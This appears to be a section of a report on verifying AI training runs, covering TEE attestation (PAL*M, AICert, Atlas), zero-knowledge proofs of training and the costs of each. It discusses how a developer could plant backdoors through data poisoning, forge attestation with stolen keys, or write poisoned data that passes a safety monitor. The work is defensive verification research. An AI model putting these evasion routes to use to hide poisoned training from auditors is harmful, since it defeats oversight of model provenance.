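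Volunteers make many of the quantized files that people run, and they package the chat template in the same file as the weights. The original developer's signature doesn't cover these files. But the template is readable text, so a user can compare it line by line with the developer's version, which nobody can usefully do with 671 billion weights.

### An attested training run

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. Even the operating system cannot read or change a program inside it. As Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, the hardware also computes a measurement, a hash of the exact software it has loaded, and signs a report containing it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Someone elsewhere can check the signature and compare the measurement with the hash of the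 software they expected.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, apply this to language models. They use an Intel processor that isolates a whole virtual machine and an Nvidia H100 chip with matching security features. A training run goes roughly like this:

1. Whoever requests the run sends a random number, so that nobody can answer later with an old report.
2. The processor measures the virtual machine's software before starting it.
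3. The Nvidia chip supplies its own signed statement about its firmware and settings.
4. The training program hashes the model design, the settings and every training example it uses.
5. When training ends, the program hashes the finished weights.
6. The Intel hardware signs a report that contains the random number and all the hashes.

The verifier checks the signatures, the random number and the software measurements, then compares the hash of the weights with the hash of the downloaded file. If everything matches, this program produced the file from a dataset with the stated hash, and the developer never has to show anyone the dataset.

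The fourth step is harder than it sounds. A large training set doesn't fit in protected memory, so it stays on an ordinary disk, where the developer could swap an example after the program had hashed the file. The program therefore has to hash each example at the moment it reads it. But training usually takes examples in random order, and an ordinary hash of the whole sequence would depend on that order. PAL\*M multiplies the hashes instead:

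H = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n), modulo a large prime

Here h turns an example and its position in the dataset into a large number. The product changes if someone replaces an example or swaps two of them on the disk, but not if the program reads the examples in a different order. A verifier worried about backdoors planted through data order therefore has to check how the measured program shuffles the examples.

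The largest model that Chantasantitam and colleagues trained from scratch was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Hashing each example as it was read added 24 minutes to a run of nearly seven hours. When the whole dataset fitted in protected memory, the program could hash it just once, which took about two seconds. For LoRA fine-tuning of three models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, the extra work took at most 2.3% of the total time. These figures exclude any time added by the secure hardware itself, because the comparison runs used it too.

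*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the H100 and H200 have to pass data through encrypted buffers, which slows training substantially, and that only Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips have full support. PAL\*M used a single chip and leaves training across many machines to future work. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would be more than 300 years on one chip.

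Ge and colleagues propose a design for older chips. Ordinary GPUs do the heavy calculation, while a program in the processor's TEE holds the weights and repeats a random sample of the GPUs' work. In their tests with language models, this added 4.4% to 14.9% to the training time, whereas training entirely inside the processor took eight to nine times as long. They aimed to certify a privacy method that adds noise during training. They found that a trainer who falsified fewer than 50 updates gained little, as measured by accuracy and leaks of private data. They did not test whether 50 false updates could plant a backdoor.

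### Systems that trust more parties

Mithril Security, a startup, released an earlier system, AICert, in 2024 with the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. AICert relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component found in most servers that stores hashes of the software a computer loads. The *AICert tech overview* describes how the system rents a cloud machine, records the hash of the inputs in one register of the TPM, fine-tunes the model, and records the hash of the result in another. The system then requests a signed copy of the registers. A TPM does not isolate the training from the machine's operator, so users of AICert have to trust the cloud company.

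Mithril Security states in its documentation that AICert can only certify that specific code ran on some data. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) goes too far in claiming that a verifier can use the system to attest that fine-tuning "did not introduce any backdoors", since the article also concedes that the project has yet to address poisoned data. The 2024 version was a proof of concept for fine-tuning on public data and had no outside audit.

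Intel's Atlas produces a signed record of each stage of a model's history, from data preparation to deployment, and a separate service keeps the records so that others can check them. A verifier can link the stages by checking that the output hash of each one equals the input hash of the next. Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas on fine-tuning two small models, BERT and a model that ranks search results. Chantasantitam and colleagues object that Atlas doesn't cover GPU computation and that it hashes whole files, so someone could still change the data between hashing and use.

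A developer can also let a third party run the training. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that trains models for customers and signs a record of each job's data and environment. This works without special chips if the verifier trusts the platform, but a lab with secret data and its own data center has little reason to outsource a large training run.

### When the suspect owns the machines

PAL\*M and Atlas are not designed to protect against physical attacks on the hardware. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack of this kind. They built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. The encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text, which let the researchers recover the keys that Intel machines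 use to sign attestation reports. With forged reports, they could also defeat the attestation of Nvidia's secure GPUs. Two other attacks announced that autumn, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on servers with an older type of memory. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand such physical attacks.

This answer may be acceptable for a hospital that rents a secure machine from a large cloud company, which guards its buildings and has little to gain from attacking its own servers. It is much less acceptable when the verifier suspects the developer and the developer owns the servers. A lab that extracted one signing key could produce a valid report that pairs the hash of a clean dataset with the hash of backdoored weights. The equipment needed to extract the key would cost almost nothing compared with the training.

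The lab could instead train in somebody else's data center or let inspectors guard its machines, but then the verifier has to trust the operator or the inspectors. The verifier also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) considers this a serious problem for agreements between countries, because only a few companies make such hardware.

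### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check that a computation was correct without seeing its secret inputs or trusting any chip. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual approach for training. The trainer commits to a dataset by publishing a short fingerprint of it, then proves that running the training algorithm on this data with a random seed produced the final model. The examples and the intermediate results stay secret. The training procedure is usually revealed, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), because the proof has to specify which procedure the trainer followed.

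The fingerprint is often the top of a Merkle tree. The trainer hashes every item, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. The trainer can later show that a document was among a billion by revealing the document and about 30 hashes.

Checking the training would be pointless if the verifier had to repeat all of it. An older shortcut for matrix multiplication, Freivalds' algorithm, shows how a random test can avoid this. To check whether C really is the product of two matrices A and B, the verifier picks a random vector r and tests whether

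A(Br) = Cr

For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, computing the product the ordinary way takes a trillion multiplications, while the test takes about 300 million. A wrong C almost never passes. Proof systems use related methods to check the matrix multiplications that make up most of training, and they also hide the numbers in the matrices.

These methods need exact arithmetic on whole numbers. AI chips use rounded numbers, which can make the two sides of the equation differ even when C is correct. Most systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers first, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one a GPU would normally perform. Every intermediate value also becomes part of the proof. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one LoRA step for a model with 7 billion parameters uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total,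 which fits on one chip only because the program handles the layers one at a time.

*zkDL* (2023) introduced what it calls the first zero-knowledge proof for deep-learning training, for networks with tens of millions of parameters. Later systems prove different things, so their times are not directly comparable:

| System | What one proof covers | Model | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | One training iteration | VGG11, an image model | About 15 minutes |
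| VeriLoRA | One LoRA fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes |
| VeriDP | The privacy steps for one training example | Up to 11 million parameters | 0.3 to 8.5 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's result on one text of 512 tokens | 13 billion parameters | About 2 minutes |

VeriLoRA's proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the training step. If the same ratio held for pretraining, proving DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million run would cost more than $5 billion. Peigné and colleagues cite a much higher ratio for training in general, about 500,000, which would bring the cost for V3 to $2.8 trillion.

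*zkLLMPoT* proves only that a finished model reaches a claimed result on texts that an auditor picks, so the computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on the number of training steps. But a backdoored model would pass as easily as a clean one unless the auditor happened to pick a text with the trigger.

### A plan for the largest training runs

Peigné and colleagues argue that zero-knowledge proofs could work for the largest models if the proofs checked only random samples of the training. Before the run, the trainer publishes a fingerprint of the dataset, the starting weights and a detailed description of one training step. During the run, it publishes fingerprints of six intermediate results in every layer at every step. Meanwhile, an auditor's devices hash the traffic between the machines so that the trainer can't invent a run.

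The auditor then picks a step and asks about some of its numbers. The trainer repeats that step on its own chips and proves that the requested numbers match the published fingerprints and follow from the correct arithmetic. The proof checks the chip's actual rounding, so the trainer doesn't have to convert the model to whole numbers. The trainer can also keep the description of the training step secret.

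If 1% of the numbers in an intermediate result are false, the chance that 4,605 random checks miss them all is about 1 in 10²⁰. If only 0.001% are false, the chance is about 95%.

Peigné and colleagues estimate the cost for a 405-billion-parameter model with a $100 million training budget. The trainer would spend another 2% to 10%, mostly on making the arithmetic exactly repeatable, and the proofs would cost about $326,000. Proving one complete training step would take 1,024 GPUs seven hours, so the plan includes only ten such proofs in a run of 100,000 steps, along with about 10,600 smaller checks.

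Nobody has built the system, despite the paper's title. The researchers measured the cost of repeatable arithmetic on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight chips, but most other figures are estimates. They think a working version is about three years away and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is the backward pass, the part of training that works out how to change the weights, because nobody has proved it for a full language model with the chip's own arithmetic. Hardware errors are another problem, because a run of this size would probably contain hundreds of them and a dishonest trainer could try to pass off deliberate changes as errors.

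The first version would not cover V3 or R1, because it excludes reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models such as V3, which use only part of their weights for each token. The researchers suggest that the first kind of reinforcement learning to add should be R1's, which uses rewards that a program can check. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a competing design in which verifiers would examine the evidence on isolated computers, with zero-knowledge proofs as a backup if they mature.

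The plan is also better suited to limits on computing power, its immediate purpose, than to backdoors. Suppose a trainer uses α times as much data as it declared. The chance that Q random checks of the input catch this is

P = 1 − α^(−Q)

If a trainer uses 10% more data than it declared, 49 checks have a 99% chance of detecting the excess. By the same formula, an auditor would need about 11 million checks to have the same chance of finding the gibberish backdoor's 250 documents in a trillion-token corpus, assuming the trainer had left them out of the declared dataset. Every check would pass if the trainer had declared them.

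### What a verifier learns about secret data

An attestation shows the verifier which code ran. Xie and colleagues emphasize that this does not make the code benign. Similarly, attesting to which data was used does not make the data benign. Someone who can't read a secret dataset learns nothing about its contents from a hash, but the hash does prevent the developer from later claiming that it used a different dataset. An auditor who reads the data under a confidentiality agreement, or a court that orders the developer to hand it over, can confirm that it matches the hash.

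The developer can also prove facts about the committed data without revealing it. This could be most useful after someone notices a problem. If users found that a certain phrase made a model misbehave, the developer could prove how often the phrase appeared in the training set. But investigators couldn't search the rest of the data for a cause, which they can do with Olmo.

Developers could also prove in advance that their data passed a named filter. PAL\*M can attest that a given program turned one dataset into another, so a developer could run the filter in secure hardware and then show that training used the filtered dataset. In a test with a different kind of processing, attestation added one second to a four-minute job when the data fitted in memory and more than two minutes when the program read it from disk. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes a similar proof using cryptography.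 The proof fails if the trainer skips an update, changes the settings or uses an example that breaks the declared policy. It hides even which examples the trainer used.

Peigné and colleagues would instead apply a public classifier to a random sample and prove that the share of flagged items is low. This takes less work but can easily miss rare poison. If a million sampled documents all passed, a corpus of 600 million could still contain about 1,800 that the classifier would flag, seven times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed.

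Even a proof that covers every document shows only that each one passed the filter. The experiment by Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed that harmful data can pass a safety monitor if its writer can practice against that monitor. Proofs about where the data came from have a similar weakness. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that a trusted computer can certify that a program fetched a page from a particular website, but not that the page is correct. The developer might control the website.

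An attested fine-tuning run on a Qwen model would certify only the fine-tuning, so a verifier would need a separate certificate from Alibaba for the base model.

### Certificates for finished models

DeepSeek published no attestation of R1's training. The publications on AICert, Atlas and PAL\*M identify no major open-weight developer that has released a model with attested training.

DeepSeek can't simply add a certificate to R1 now, because secure hardware can only report on a computation it carries out. If the original training was exactly repeatable and DeepSeek kept everything needed to repeat it, the company could rerun the training inside a TEE and show that the weights match. A zero-knowledge proof made from saved records is possible in principle, but it would take the same enormous amount of computation as any other proof of a full run. The plan by Peigné and colleagues requires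 fingerprints and network recordings made during training, which nobody can produce afterward.

Companies can still certify what they do to R1 from now on. PAL\*M can attest quantization by linking the hash of the original weights to the hash of the smaller copy. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, attestation added 39 seconds to a 13-minute job. A volunteer who uploads a quantized model could use such a report to show that they only rounded the weights, so users would not need to download the original and quantize it themselves. Perplexity and Microsoft could have attested their re-training of R1 in a similar way, if the hardware could handle a model of that size. Their customers would then have known that the new weights came from DeepSeek's published file and a fixed set of examples, but not what the file or the examples contained.
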